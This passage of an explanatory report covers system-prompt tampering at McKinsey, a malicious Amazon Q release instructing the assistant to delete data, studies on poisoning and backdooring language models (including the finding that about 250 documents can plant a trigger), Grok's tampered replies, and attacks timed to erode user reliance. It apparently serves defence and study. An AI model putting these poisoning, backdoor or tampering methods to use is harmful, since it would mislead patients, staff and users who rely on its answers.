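The statement also does not mention data about employees. CodeWall reported that its agent could read individual employees' search histories, which reveal what each person was working on. The AI Incident Database's *McKinsey & Company* page lists the firm's employees and consultants among those the incident affected.

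Investigators look for unusual reading and copying of data to find out what an intruder took, and a large theft may show up as a surge in traffic. Altering one sentence barely affects traffic, so investigators have to compare the stored instructions with copies they know to be good to find out what an intruder changed.

Repairing the flaw prevents further theft through the same route but doesn't restore an altered prompt. If an intruder had rewritten one of Lilli's prompts in January, the repair on 2 March would have left the new text in place, and consultants would have kept receiving the intruder's advice after McKinsey declared the system fixed.

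CodeWall claimed that a modified prompt "leaves no log trail". Kiledjian called this too absolute, because some companies log changes to their databases and keep old versions of their settings. So whether tampering leaves evidence depends largely on what a company was already recording.

Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026), from the business school's Accountable AI Lab, recommends that companies ask two more questions after an incident: whether anyone altered the model's behaviour, and whether they need to recheck its past outputs. McKinsey could have answered the first by saying that it had compared every prompt with the approved version for the whole time the flaw existed and found no unauthorised change. A company can say this only if it kept the approved versions somewhere the intruder couldn't reach.

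### A tampered release of Amazon's coding assistant

In July 2025 an outsider did get a malicious change into a released AI product. Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant available as an extension for Visual Studio Code, a popular program for writing software. According to *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), a bulletin from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, an automated process had an access token with overly broad permissions. The outsider used the token to add malicious code to the extension's public source code, and that code automatically went into version 1.84.0.

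The attacker was using Amazon's own update to give instructions to Amazon's assistant on customers' computers. The planted code was meant to call a related Amazon Q assistant that works by typed commands, according to *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), an entry on the flaw by the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE. The code instructed the assistant to delete data from those computers, as McLaughlin reported in *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool*.

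The release process let the attacker's code through, but customers escaped harm because a syntax error kept it from running properly. AWS concluded that the code had changed nothing in any customer's systems. It then replaced the credentials, withdrew version 1.84.0, released 1.85.0 and told customers to stop using the old version.

AWS's account of the incident changed within two days. In the first version of its bulletin, dated 23 July, AWS wrote that someone had "attempted" an unapproved modification and that it had affected no end-users. By 25 July, AWS acknowledged that it had distributed the malicious code with the extension. The two versions are compatible if "affected" means "harmed", but a programmer who read only the first was unlikely to guess that the code might be on her computer.

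Still, customers could find out whether they had the altered version, because AWS named the release and published its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file. A change to Lilli's prompts would have produced no new release for McKinsey to name or withdraw. McKinsey would have had to reconstruct the history of changes from its own records, if it had any.

Amazon's version history helped after the attack but didn't prevent it. In a companion bulletin, AWS (2025) advised customers not to let automated systems build code from untrusted contributors, and to remove unneeded write permissions. In January 2026, AWS disclosed that security researchers had found a related weakness in four other Amazon code repositories. AWS's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026) reports that the company audited its logs and found that nobody else had exploited the weakness. McKinsey's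 statement left the question of tampering open.

AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes another flaw in the Amazon Q plugins. Opening a malicious project could make the software run commands hidden in the project's settings, but only if the user had agreed to trust the project when asked.

### Protecting the people who use internal assistants

The most direct protection is to store system prompts where the assistant's everyday software can't change them. According to Choda, commands sent through the flaw in Lilli ran with the application's database permissions, which included reading chats and writing prompts. A search function needs to record queries, but it doesn't need to edit the assistant's instructions. If McKinsey had given recording queries and editing prompts separate permissions, the flaw would still have exposed data, but the intruder couldn't have used it to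 rewrite a prompt.

A company should also keep every past version of its prompts and record who made each change and when. Choda recommends reviewing changes, signing or hashing the approved text, and raising an alert whenever anyone edits a prompt directly in the database.

To sign a prompt, the person who approves it uses a secret key to calculate a signature from the exact text. The assistant's software checks the signature before loading the prompt. If an intruder has changed even one word, the check fails, and the software can load the last approved version instead. A hash stored beside the prompt gives weaker protection, because an intruder who can rewrite the prompt can also replace the hash with a new one. A signature prevents this only if the secret key is kept outside the database.

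Signatures don't stop a dishonest insider who has authority to sign, or help if the approver misses a subtle fault like the one in the number example. They also cover only what the company signs, and D'Angelo warns that an edit to the retrieval settings could change which documents an assistant retrieves even if its prompt stays the same. Signing Lilli's 95 configurations would be easy, but CodeWall also counted 3.68 million document passages in Lilli's knowledge base. Software could sign them all, but no human could review them, so a signature on a passage would show only that nobody had altered it since the system took it in.

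This advice predates 2026. The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) appeared 13 months before CodeWall's test. Under the code, developers should keep an audit trail that includes prompts. They should also log changes to system prompts and make the log accessible, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025). Ashurst, another law firm, explains that operators should monitor their systems for sudden or gradual changes in behaviour.

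One way to monitor behaviour is to ask the assistant a fixed set of questions every day and compare its answers with approved ones. This should catch a broad change, such as the removal of a safety rule, but it can easily miss a narrow one. Suppose a rewritten prompt alters the answer to one question in 200. A random set of 100 test questions has only a 39 per cent chance of including an affected one:

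1 − 0.995^100 ≈ 0.39

With 500 questions the chance rises to 92 per cent, but the checker still has to recognise the difference, and language models often word the same answer differently. The checker would do better to choose questions on which a false answer would benefit someone, such as the merits of a particular supplier or acquisition.

Employees see far more of the assistant's answers than any test covers, so they need an easy way to report odd ones without having to decide whether there has been an attack. In Lit and colleagues' experiment, nobody reported suspecting the deception, even among those who rejected the bad advice, so a form for reporting "tampering" would probably go unused. A button for reporting an answer that seems wrong would collect more reports, which should go to people who can spot several complaints about the same subject. Reports should go through a channel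 outside the assistant, because an intruder who controls the prompt could make it tell the employee that everything is fine. Staff also need to know that a report won't count against them.

Finally, a company needs a plan for rechecking work done while the system was compromised. The UK code expects organisations to help users contain and mitigate the effects of an incident, according to ISMS.online's *How a new code of practice could help mitigate AI risk*. If a tampered prompt altered one in 200 answers on a system that handles 500,000 prompts a month, 2,500 answers would be altered after a month, compared with about 83 if the company discovered the change after one day.

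Investigators could begin with the altered prompt, since its wording may reveal what the intruder wanted. They could then search for employees' past questions on that subject, put them to the restored assistant and compare the new answers with the original ones. A person would have to judge which differences matter. The company could tell the employees who received the bad answers, and they could work out which reports and clients were affected.

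Rechecking past advice requires stored conversations, but Choda recommends limiting how long companies keep chats and encrypting the sensitive ones, so that one flaw can't expose years of them. That is good advice, but a company that deletes chats after 30 days can't recheck what its assistant said three months ago. The best compromise is probably to encrypt the records, tightly restrict access to them, and keep them longer where the assistant helps with important decisions.

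The record should include which version of the system prompt produced each answer, both to speed up the search and to protect the employee. If a consultant gives a client bad advice because someone tampered with her firm's assistant, the record can show that the tampering caused a mistake that would otherwise look like hers.

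## Poisoned training data in medical language models

Poisoned training text is much harder to undo than a rewritten system prompt, which a company can replace with a saved copy, or a planted memory, which a user can delete. Two studies from 2025 found that an attacker would need very little poisoned text, and in the medical study the standard tests didn't reveal the damage.

### Five dollars' worth of misinformation

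In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, January 2025), Alber and colleagues at New York University simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular collection of text for training language models. They used AI to generate 150,000 false medical articles within 24 hours, as Tangermann reported in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*. In one test, they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001 per cent) with misinformation about vaccines. The 2,000 articles this required cost five US dollars to generate and increased the model's harmful content by 4.8 per cent.

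A relative increase of 4.8 per cent is modest. If a clean model gave 200 harmful answers to a set of questions, the poisoned model would give about ten more. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025), a review of medical language models, also describes the questions as adversarial, so patients who ask ordinary questions might see less harm. But five dollars is a very low price for even ten more harmful answers, and a popular model answers far more questions than any test contains.

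An attacker could poison training data without breaking into any system. NYU Langone, New York University's medical centre, describes how someone could put false articles online shortly before a known date when software collects web pages for training. The articles could be hidden in invisible code on an ordinary page. The team's example was a made-up study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia. The Pile, a dataset used to train language models, includes carefully selected medical research, but Artsi and colleagues report that about 27.4 per cent of its medical concepts come from unmoderated web sources.

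Alber and colleagues changed the training text directly, so their experiment doesn't show how many planted articles would survive a developer's collection and filtering. It also doesn't show that any commercial model is poisoned. NYU Langone writes that the team injected misinformation into popular models "such as GPT-4 and LlaMA 2", but this is probably a mistake, since outsiders can't change the text OpenAI first used to train GPT-4. The same account says the simulated attack targeted The Pile.

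The team also tried to repair the poisoned models by changing their prompts and by training them further to follow instructions, but neither worked, according to TechSpot. A hospital therefore can't count on a carefully worded system prompt to correct what a model learned from false articles. The web also contains plenty of medical misinformation that can have the same effect, even though nobody wrote it to poison a model.

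### Why the test scores stayed the same

Developers usually show how good a medical model is with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. Alber and colleagues found that their poisoned models did as well as clean ones on routinely used public benchmarks. A buyer who compared the scores would have had no reason to prefer the clean model.

*Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports much the same result from a different attack. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training the finished model further on summaries of 1,000 real patient notes, each paired with an answer. One version learned from sound answers and another from harmful ones, such as advice against the COVID-19 vaccine with a plausible-sounding medical reason. The researchers then tested both versions on data from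 200 other patients and on MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions.

| Advice the attacker wanted to change | Patients who got it, clean model | Patients who got it, poisoned model | MedQA score, clean | MedQA score, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending the vaccine | 99.5% | 20.4% | 81.9% | 78.9% |
| Recommending a dangerous drug combination | 0.5% | 60.2% | 80.8% | 80.2% |
| Recommending an MRI scan | 45.5% | 97.0% | 80.2% | 81.5% |

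The model that learned to order unnecessary scans scored slightly higher on the exam than its counterpart trained on clean data. Yang and colleagues call the differences in scores negligible, but this somewhat understates the gap on another benchmark, MedMCQA. There, the model that advised against vaccines scored 69.9 per cent and its clean counterpart 73.6 per cent, a difference almost four times its standard error. The researchers could see this gap only because they had also trained the clean model. A hospital would have no clean version for comparison, so a score of 69.9 per cent would look like that of a slightly weaker model.

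Benchmarks miss this kind of attack because they cover all of medicine, while an attacker targets one or two subjects. As in the example of the packaging suppliers, overall accuracy may fall by only half a percentage point. The standard error of the MedQA scores was about 1.1 percentage points, so nobody could distinguish such a fall from chance. The exam questions are also about facts or diagnoses, and a model can answer them correctly while giving bad advice about a particular patient.

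Asking a model directly about vaccines wouldn't show whether it had been poisoned either. Among the unpoisoned models, GPT-4 recommended the vaccine for every patient, while one version of Meta's Llama 2 recommended it for only 8 per cent. The poisoned GPT-4o recommended it for 20.4 per cent, so a tester who didn't know which model had been attacked might well have picked Llama 2. To recognise the attack, the tester would need to compare GPT-4o's answers with those it gave before the change.

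Benchmark scores are limited evidence even without an attacker. Artsi and colleagues describe a diagnosis test on more than 2,400 real patient cases in which physicians were right 88 to 93 per cent of the time. The best model was 16 to 25 percentage points behind, although such models do well on medical exams. A high score is still useful, since a model that fails medical exams is unlikely to be good at medicine. But the score measures only what Mayer and colleagues call ability, so it gives a hospital no evidence about whether someone has tampered with the model.

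### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues proposed checking a model's answers instead of repairing the model. Their software uses a biomedical knowledge graph, which is a database of relations between medical concepts, such as which drugs treat which diseases. It picks out the medical terms in an answer, looks for the claimed relation in the graph, and flags the claim if the graph doesn't support it. According to NYU Langone, the software works in near-real time, with any language model, on ordinary consumer hardware. The relations in the graph are fixed, so a person can look up why the software flagged a claim.

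The software caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful content. Artsi and colleagues give its precision, the share of flagged content that really was harmful, as 81.3 per cent, and its F1 score, which combines the two, as 85.7 per cent. These figures don't quite fit together. With R for the share caught and P for precision,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The reported precision of 81.3 per cent is probably a slip, because an F1 of 85.7 per cent and a recall of 91.9 per cent require a precision of about 80.3 per cent. The difference hardly matters in practice, since about one warning in five was false either way. The software missed about one harmful passage in twelve.

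False warnings would be a bigger problem in a hospital than these figures suggest, because most answers there are harmless. If half of the passages in the test were harmful, the software must have flagged about 22.5 per cent of the harmless ones to reach that precision. At that rate, if a hospital's assistant produced 10,000 passages, 100 of them harmful, the software would catch 92 of the harmful ones and also flag about 2,230 harmless ones, so only one warning in 25 would be right. Doctors would soon click past the warnings, as users do when an AI agent asks for approval too often.

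The figure of one half is an assumption, and a hospital could do better by checking only the claims that can hurt someone, such as doses and drug combinations. But it should ask any supplier of such a filter how many false warnings staff can expect in a normal week, because that number can't be worked out from the filter's precision in a test with many harmful answers.

A hospital that checks its assistant against a knowledge graph or a set of guidelines also has to protect those references from tampering, because an altered reference makes the check unreliable. *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools* tested whether medical models could recognise guidelines that someone had altered, for example by removing a drug warning or changing a dose. In 5,332 tests with dangerous changes, the models chose the altered guideline 2,984 times, or 56 per cent. GPT-4.1 was very good at spotting invented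 citations and outdated versions, but was no better than other models at spotting changes to the medical meaning.

Yang and colleagues looked for signs of poisoning inside the model. Fine-tuning on harmful answers left some of its parameters with unusually large values, and shrinking these values reduced the attack's success on one task from 100 to 72 per cent, though it helped less on others. The researchers point out that identifying unusual values requires a clean model for comparison. Rewording the questions also weakened the attack on GPT-4o, but not after the researchers added reworded questions to the poisoned examples. When they asked GPT-4 to tell harmful answers from sound ones, its accuracy was below 1 per cent. Random guessing would do better, so the figure presumably means that GPT-4 accepted nearly all of the harmful answers.

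### A fixed number of documents

Earlier studies of poisoning assumed that an attacker has to control a certain share of the training text, such as 0.1 per cent. If so, large models should be harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that this protection may not exist. The researchers came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

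The researchers tested a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a chosen phrase, called the trigger. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of normal text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. A model trained on such documents should write normally until it sees the trigger, then produce gibberish. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each model's training text.

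They measured the gibberish by its perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens in the output and pᵢ is the probability the model assigned to token i. A perplexity of 50 means the text is about as unpredictable as a random choice among 50 equally likely tokens. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size by the end of training. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the poisoned documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of its training tokens. The smallest model was, if anything, the least affected. According to Anthropic, its perplexity rose by about 240, while the two largest models reached 400 to 500. The team's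 likely explanation is that large models learn more from each example, which makes up for the additional clean text.

Some arithmetic shows the difference between a share and a count. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate of 11 trillion training tokens for a very large model.

| Training text | Documents needed for a 0.1% share | Documents needed if the count is fixed |
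|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600 million parameters) | about 7,100 | 250 |
| 260 billion tokens (13 billion parameters) | about 155,000 | 250 |
| 11 trillion tokens | about 6.5 million | 250, if the pattern continues |

Generating even 6.5 million documents would cost only about 55,000 dollars at the price Alber and colleagues paid, so money was never much of an obstacle. But the attacker would also have to publish those millions of strange pages where developers collect text, without anyone noticing. One person with a few websites could publish 250 documents. Larger training sets also draw on more sources, which gives the attacker more places to put the documents without requiring more of them.

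Anthropic is less worried about attackers than this suggests. It argues that attackers' main difficulty has always been getting a particular page into the training text, and that anyone who could guarantee this for one page could make the page longer. It also thinks that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, who can inspect the text and the model after the attacker has committed to a method. This is reasonable for developers, but a hospital usually can't inspect the text or the model.

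### Why 250 may not be enough for medical lies

It is unusually easy to teach a model to produce gibberish after a secret phrase, and this would do little harm to a patient because a doctor would ignore a page of random words. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour because they could measure it without further training. They also made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German after a trigger, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the training data. Training on clean text afterwards slowly weakened this backdoor. They didn't test whether the backdoors would survive the full training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers had found it harder to plant more harmful behaviours, such as writing insecure code.

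Clean documents don't contain a backdoor's secret trigger phrase, so the model learns how to respond to it only from the poisoned documents, however much other text is in the training set. False claims about vaccines are contradicted by true ones, and a larger training set contains more true ones. It is therefore quite possible that an attacker would need a fixed number of poisoned documents to plant a backdoor, but closer to a fixed share of the training data to make the model repeat medical misinformation.

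The fine-tuning experiments fit this explanation. Souly and colleagues trained a Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the attack's success, but most of the added examples were harmless instructions unrelated to the trigger. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, there was no trigger, and clean and poisoned examples gave opposite answers to the same questions. The share of poisoned examples strongly affected the attack's success. For CT scans and X-rays, the attack reached full strength only when about 75 per cent of the examples were poisoned.

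The two kinds of attack also threaten different people. A backdoor is useful to an attacker who can get the trigger into the model's input, for example in a document that a hospital's AI assistant will read. Misinformation without a trigger can reach any patient who asks about the subject, but testers can also find it by asking. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) deals with the second kind of attack, and *ToxScreen* (2026) with ways to tell whether a model is poisoned.

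All of these attacks were experiments, so they show what is possible, not how often it happens. Poisoning would be hard to recognise in a hospital because a model can also repeat a false claim just because one appears in a patient's notes. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a study of nine models that found this.

### What to ask a supplier

A hospital should first ask the supplier where the training text came from. Many suppliers build on another company's model, so they should name that model and say who trained it further and on what data. Artsi and colleagues cite FUTURE-AI, a guideline by more than 100 experts, which calls for clear documentation of training data, model design and later updates. For medical text, the supplier should be able to say how much came from edited sources and how much from pages that anyone can change. If the supplier doesn't know, as will often be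 the case for the original model, the hospital should rely more on its own tests.

Inspecting a sample of the text is less useful than knowing who could write to each source and whether the supplier kept a copy of what it collected, which investigators could search if someone later reported a problem. The 13-billion-parameter model's training data contained 250 poisoned documents among about 155 million, so a reviewer would have to read nearly 1.9 million random documents for a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one. Software can search faster, but someone has to tell it what to look for.

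The hospital should also ask for tests by someone who doesn't profit from the sale. The tests should include open-ended questions about realistic patients, with clinicians judging the answers, and should focus on advice that could injure someone or make money for someone else. If a pharmacist wrote ten such questions, they would probably cover dangerous drug combinations, and the poisoned GPT-4o recommended one for 60 per cent of patients. The hospital should keep the questions secret and save the answers to compare with the next version's. Even good tests won't find a backdoor if nobody knows the trigger.

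Suppliers change their models often, so one test before the purchase isn't enough. Artsi and colleagues report that hospitals are beginning to put each new version through automatic tests and then run it in the background, logging its answers without showing them to staff. The hospital can then compare the new version with an earlier one, which the tester in the vaccine example couldn't do, but this only helps if the earlier version wasn't poisoned.

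Once the assistant is in use, something outside the model should check its riskiest answers. For drug interactions, hospitals already have better tools than a language model. In one study described by Artsi and colleagues, GPT-4 found 80 clinically relevant interactions in real patients' medication lists, while the standard method found 280. An assistant that drafts a prescription should pass it through the existing interaction software, which will flag a dangerous pair whether the model was poisoned or just wrong. The supplier should also agree to investigate any odd advice that staff report and to tell its other customers about it.

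Finally, the hospital needs a way to stop using the model. In its guidance on language models in health, the World Health Organization calls for incident reports and a way to update or withdraw a model, according to a summary by Artsi and colleagues. Hospitals can also set up software to restore the previous version automatically when a new one performs badly. This works well against a bad update or poisoned fine-tuning. But if the poison was in the original training text, the previous version probably contains it too, and so may a rival product built on the same model. The contract should therefore require the supplier to say which original model each version uses, and the hospital should make sure its staff can work without the assistant until it is replaced.

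## How trust changes once a compromise is known

A poisoned medical model harms people who don't know it is compromised. Once they find out, they can stop using it, check its answers more closely or carry on as before. It is hard to say which they will choose, because few compromises have become public while many people were using the system. The clearest case involves Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which replies publicly to users of Musk's social network X.

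### Grok in May 2025

On 14 May 2025, X users who asked Grok about baseball, video games or a streaming service's new name got replies about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that Musk had repeatedly amplified. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photo from a dog show, asked "is this true?" and got a reply on the same subject (Newsday, 2025). When users objected, Grok apologised but then returned to the subject, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

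*Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'* (Nolan and Smith, 2025) reports that Grok also claimed to be following its makers' orders. A chatbot's account of itself is weak evidence because models often invent reasons, but Grok's turned out to be partly right.

Late the next day, xAI announced that an employee had bypassed its review process and made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt at 3.15 on Wednesday morning, Pacific time. The change instructed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI restored the earlier prompt and promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that anyone could comment on each change. It also promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review and to set up a team to monitor Grok's answers day and night. The company hoped that publishing the prompts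 would "help strengthen your trust in Grok as a truth-seeking AI".

By xAI's account, an insider was responsible for this compromise. If a manager had approved the change, the same replies would have been misconduct by the company, and users couldn't tell which it was. They also had reason to be suspicious. In February, xAI had blamed another employee for an instruction that made Grok censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump. The Decoder reported that Grok's answers about the two men stayed milder in April tests, although xAI said it had not changed the prompt. The company may have had other ways to steer Grok, which published prompts wouldn't reveal. xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin replied "Good point" when somebody asked for openness about those too.

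People noticed the change within hours because it was clumsy. Golbeck thought whoever made it had meant the answer to come up much less often. If the instruction had affected only questions about South Africa, many readers would probably have mistaken the replies for Grok's normal output.

X apparently deleted the replies, which stopped them from spreading but also meant that someone who had believed one on Wednesday could no longer look it up on Friday. X knew which accounts had asked, so a correction under each reply would have been more useful to those users.

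### A different explanation in July

Grok failed again two months later. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated the software behind Grok's account on X, and for 16 hours the chatbot produced antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI this time blamed its own update, saying it had brought back old instructions by mistake.

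xAI staff tested Grok's instructions to find the ones responsible for its extremist replies. They identified three: not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. With these in place, Grok echoed extremism already in the conversation. xAI apologised, removed the old code and published the new prompt.

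If this explanation is right, the July failure wasn't a compromise, because nobody had made an unauthorised change. Users saw a chatbot spreading racist claims in both months, and they had only xAI's word that a bad update caused the July failure and a disobedient employee caused the other.

The July failure also exposed a gap in the remedy from May. Willison's *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* pointed out that the line about political correctness didn't appear in the history of xAI's published prompts, so a volunteer who had reviewed every published change, as xAI had invited the public to do, would have missed it. Willison recommended that xAI publish each prompt automatically when it goes into use. xAI still had its prompts online in October 2025, but readers need to know that a published prompt is the one Grok is using. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes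 deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* observed that readers would also learn little from a prompt about the training data or the methods used to shape the model's behaviour.

Willison's post also shows how people can become more suspicious than the evidence warrants. He shared an anonymous user's report that an expensive version of Grok refused to reveal its prompt, and he took this as a move away from openness. He later added that a display fault might explain it. After the previous week's events, such a fault would have been easy to mistake for deliberate secrecy.

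### Whether people stopped using Grok

Nobody seems to have surveyed Grok's users about trust before and after either incident. The available evidence is mostly about use, which increased. New installations of the Grok app rose from 52,000 a day to 197,000 by 11 July, three days after the antisemitic replies, according to ProPakistani's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Hits Wild Revenue Spike with "Waifu" Companion* (2025). But xAI had released a new model, Grok 4, on 9 July. The market research firm Appfigures reported in *Grok's Mobile Revenue More Than Doubled This Summer* that the app's monthly revenue grew from 2.6 million dollars in June to 6.8 million in August, and credited new features and Musk's promotion. Growth this fast could easily hide the loss of some users who no longer trusted Grok.

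People also kept asking Grok what was true, the use that the incidents should have damaged most. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1.67 million English-language fact-checking requests on X to Grok or Perplexity, a rival service, between February and September 2025. The period includes both incidents, but a total can't show whether requests dipped after either of them. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats. If those who disliked Grok's politics had never used it, they could lose all trust in it without changing the number of requests.

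*Fact-check?* (2026) examined 29,294 posts that users asked Grok to verify in January and February 2026. Grok typically answered within a minute, but only 30.4 per cent of its answers named a source or gave a link. X also displays Community Notes, which are corrections written by volunteers, but fewer than one in 500 of these posts showed one before somebody first asked Grok. Anyone who had learned in 2025 to doubt Grok would therefore usually have had to check the post themselves.

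These numbers don't show that people forgave Grok. *Asking Grok* (2026) found that most people who prompt Grok on X do so only once. With so many newcomers, total use can stay high even if everyone who saw the May replies has left for good, and a newcomer in 2026 may never have heard of those replies.

### Ransomware in a simulated car

*Under pressure* (Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell, 2023) tested how drivers react when an automated car shows signs of a cyber-attack. Of the 38 people recruited, 37 completed the study, which used a driving simulator built around a full-size Ford Focus. The car could steer, keep its speed and overtake by itself. Participants knew that they were responsible if it failed. They could take over whenever they wanted, but the car never prompted them to.

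Each participant took three 12-minute drives and did a word search on paper while the car drove along a motorway. One drive was normal. In another, the turn signals failed to come on as the car overtook, and nothing drew attention to this. In the third, ransomware appeared on the central screen during the manoeuvre. The message included the driver's name and a demand for £200 in bitcoin to protect personal data the driver had typed in earlier. The car drove equally well each time.

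| | Normal drive | Silent failure | Ransomware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers who took over | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| Drivers who went back to the word search | not given | 32 | 24 |
| Crashes after taking over | none | none | 1 |

Drivers took over more often after the ransomware, as the abstract says, but the difference (nine versus six) wasn't statistically significant. Significantly fewer people returned to the word search after the ransomware. Some of those who didn't return apparently let the car keep driving but wanted to monitor it.

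In the questionnaires, by contrast, average trust scores did not differ significantly between the three drives, or between the start and end of the study. Drivers who took over reported less trust than those who didn't, and Payre and colleagues treat this as evidence that the failures reduced trust. But this comparison is between different people, and those who took over may have trusted the car less all along. Only one of the six who took over after the silent failure had noticed the missing signals, and the other five may just have been nervous about overtaking.

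People's reactions to the attack were more dangerous than its direct effect on the car. One participant took over while the car was driving safely and crashed four seconds after the ransomware appeared. Participants who took over also steered less steadily than the automation.

The drivers' distrust was reasonable, because an intruder who can put a message on the screen might also be able to reach the steering, and a driver can't see how far the intrusion goes. But grabbing the wheel at motorway speed was a risky way to act on that distrust. A car that detects an intrusion should probably offer to pull over. Likewise, a company that has to switch off a compromised assistant needs an alternative that its staff have already practised using.

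### How quickly trust comes back

The automation in the ransomware study never failed, but *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) tested automation that failed and then worked again. Forty drivers used an automated car in a simulator and could watch YouTube videos during the drives. In the last of three drives, the car twice swerved hard into the neighbouring lane for about 20 seconds. Half the participants experienced this near the start and half near the end. Eight times per drive, a voice asked them to rate their current trust in the system from 1 to 7.

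Trust fell by about 31 per cent after an early failure and 35 per cent after a late one, a difference too small to be meaningful in a study of this size. Among the 20 drivers with early failures, trust was rising again ten seconds after the second swerve and recovered fully before the end of the drive, without anyone apologising or explaining what had gone wrong. These drivers also watched the road more during the failures and less afterwards.

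Ebinger and colleagues regard this as good calibration because trust closely followed the car's behaviour. They even worry that drivers miss some of the benefits of automation while trust is recovering. Their view is sensible for a fault that shows whenever it is present, but a compromised assistant may behave well only because nobody has asked it about the subject the attacker targeted.

Suppose a company announces that it has repaired its assistant, and an employee thinks it equally likely that the repair worked or failed. If it failed, one answer in 200 is still altered. She then gets 100 good answers. An unrepaired assistant would produce such a run quite often:

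0.995^100 ≈ 0.61

Her confidence in the repair should therefore rise only from 50 to 62 per cent, since 1 / (1 + 0.61) ≈ 0.62. If the fault had spoiled half of all answers, as Grok's did for some users in May, ten good answers in a row would make her more than 99.9 per cent sure of the repair. This assumes that she can recognise an altered answer. If she can't, she learns nothing from answers that look good, and only evidence from outside the conversation, such as a comparison with an approved prompt, should restore her trust.

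Loss of trust can also change how people treat a system. In *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness* (Centeio Jorge, Bouman and colleagues, 2023), 54 people worked with a virtual robot to move boxes out of a house. Those whose robot failed trusted and liked it less, and became less trustworthy partners themselves. After a compromise, office staff may likewise stop correcting an assistant's mistakes or reporting its odd answers. The company would then be much less likely to notice a second attack.

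### Attacks that drive users away

Some attackers may want people to lose trust in an AI system. A competitor could make a hospital's diagnostic system produce absurd results so that doctors abandon it. In *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust and Reliance*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2023) studied such attacks in an experiment with people. They found that trust and reliance fell most when the AI made mistakes on tasks where people were confident in their own judgement. They then designed an attacker that estimates a user's current trust and decides when to attack.

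An attacker who wants the purchasing officer to give up on the assistant needs it to make a mistake that she is certain to catch, unlike the packaging supplier, who has to target a question that she can't easily check.

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), who later ran the experiment on persuasive explanations in *When AI Persuades*, argued in a position paper that attacks on people who work with AI tend to limit themselves, because obvious errors make users stop relying on the system and the attacker can then no longer influence their decisions. They found that only nine of 9,275 papers on adversarial attacks dealt seriously with human factors. However, they tested their argument in a simulation, without human participants.

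In simplified form, their model updates reliance after every task:

rᵢ₊₁ = αrᵢ + (1 − α)dᵢ

Here rᵢ is the user's reliance on the AI at task i, dᵢ is the score the user gives to its performance on that task, and α is the weight of past experience. The user accepts the AI's answer if reliance is at or above a threshold, and otherwise decides alone. Suppose, as in the paper, that α is 0.8, the threshold is 0.7, reliance begins at 0.8 and an attacked answer scores 0.3. After one attack, reliance is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70, which is exactly the threshold, so the user still accepts the AI's answer. An immediate second attack lowers reliance to 0.62, and the user stops relying on the AI.

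In simulated runs of ten tasks, the most successful attacker attacked only twice, on the first and last tasks, and gave good answers in between to let reliance recover. Drivers in Ebinger's study regained trust within minutes, which suggests that real people might give an attacker this opportunity. The exact number of attacks means little because the researchers chose the threshold and the weights instead of measuring them in people.

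How much damage an attack does also depends on how well the user performs without the AI. Fan and colleagues assumed that the AI is wrong on 20 per cent of tasks and the user on 10 per cent. The table applies their formulas for a single attack to ten tasks, on the assumption that the attack always causes one error. The formulas give quite different results if the two error rates are swapped.

| | Errors if the person is better than the AI | Errors if the AI is better than the person |
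|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2.0 | 1.0 |
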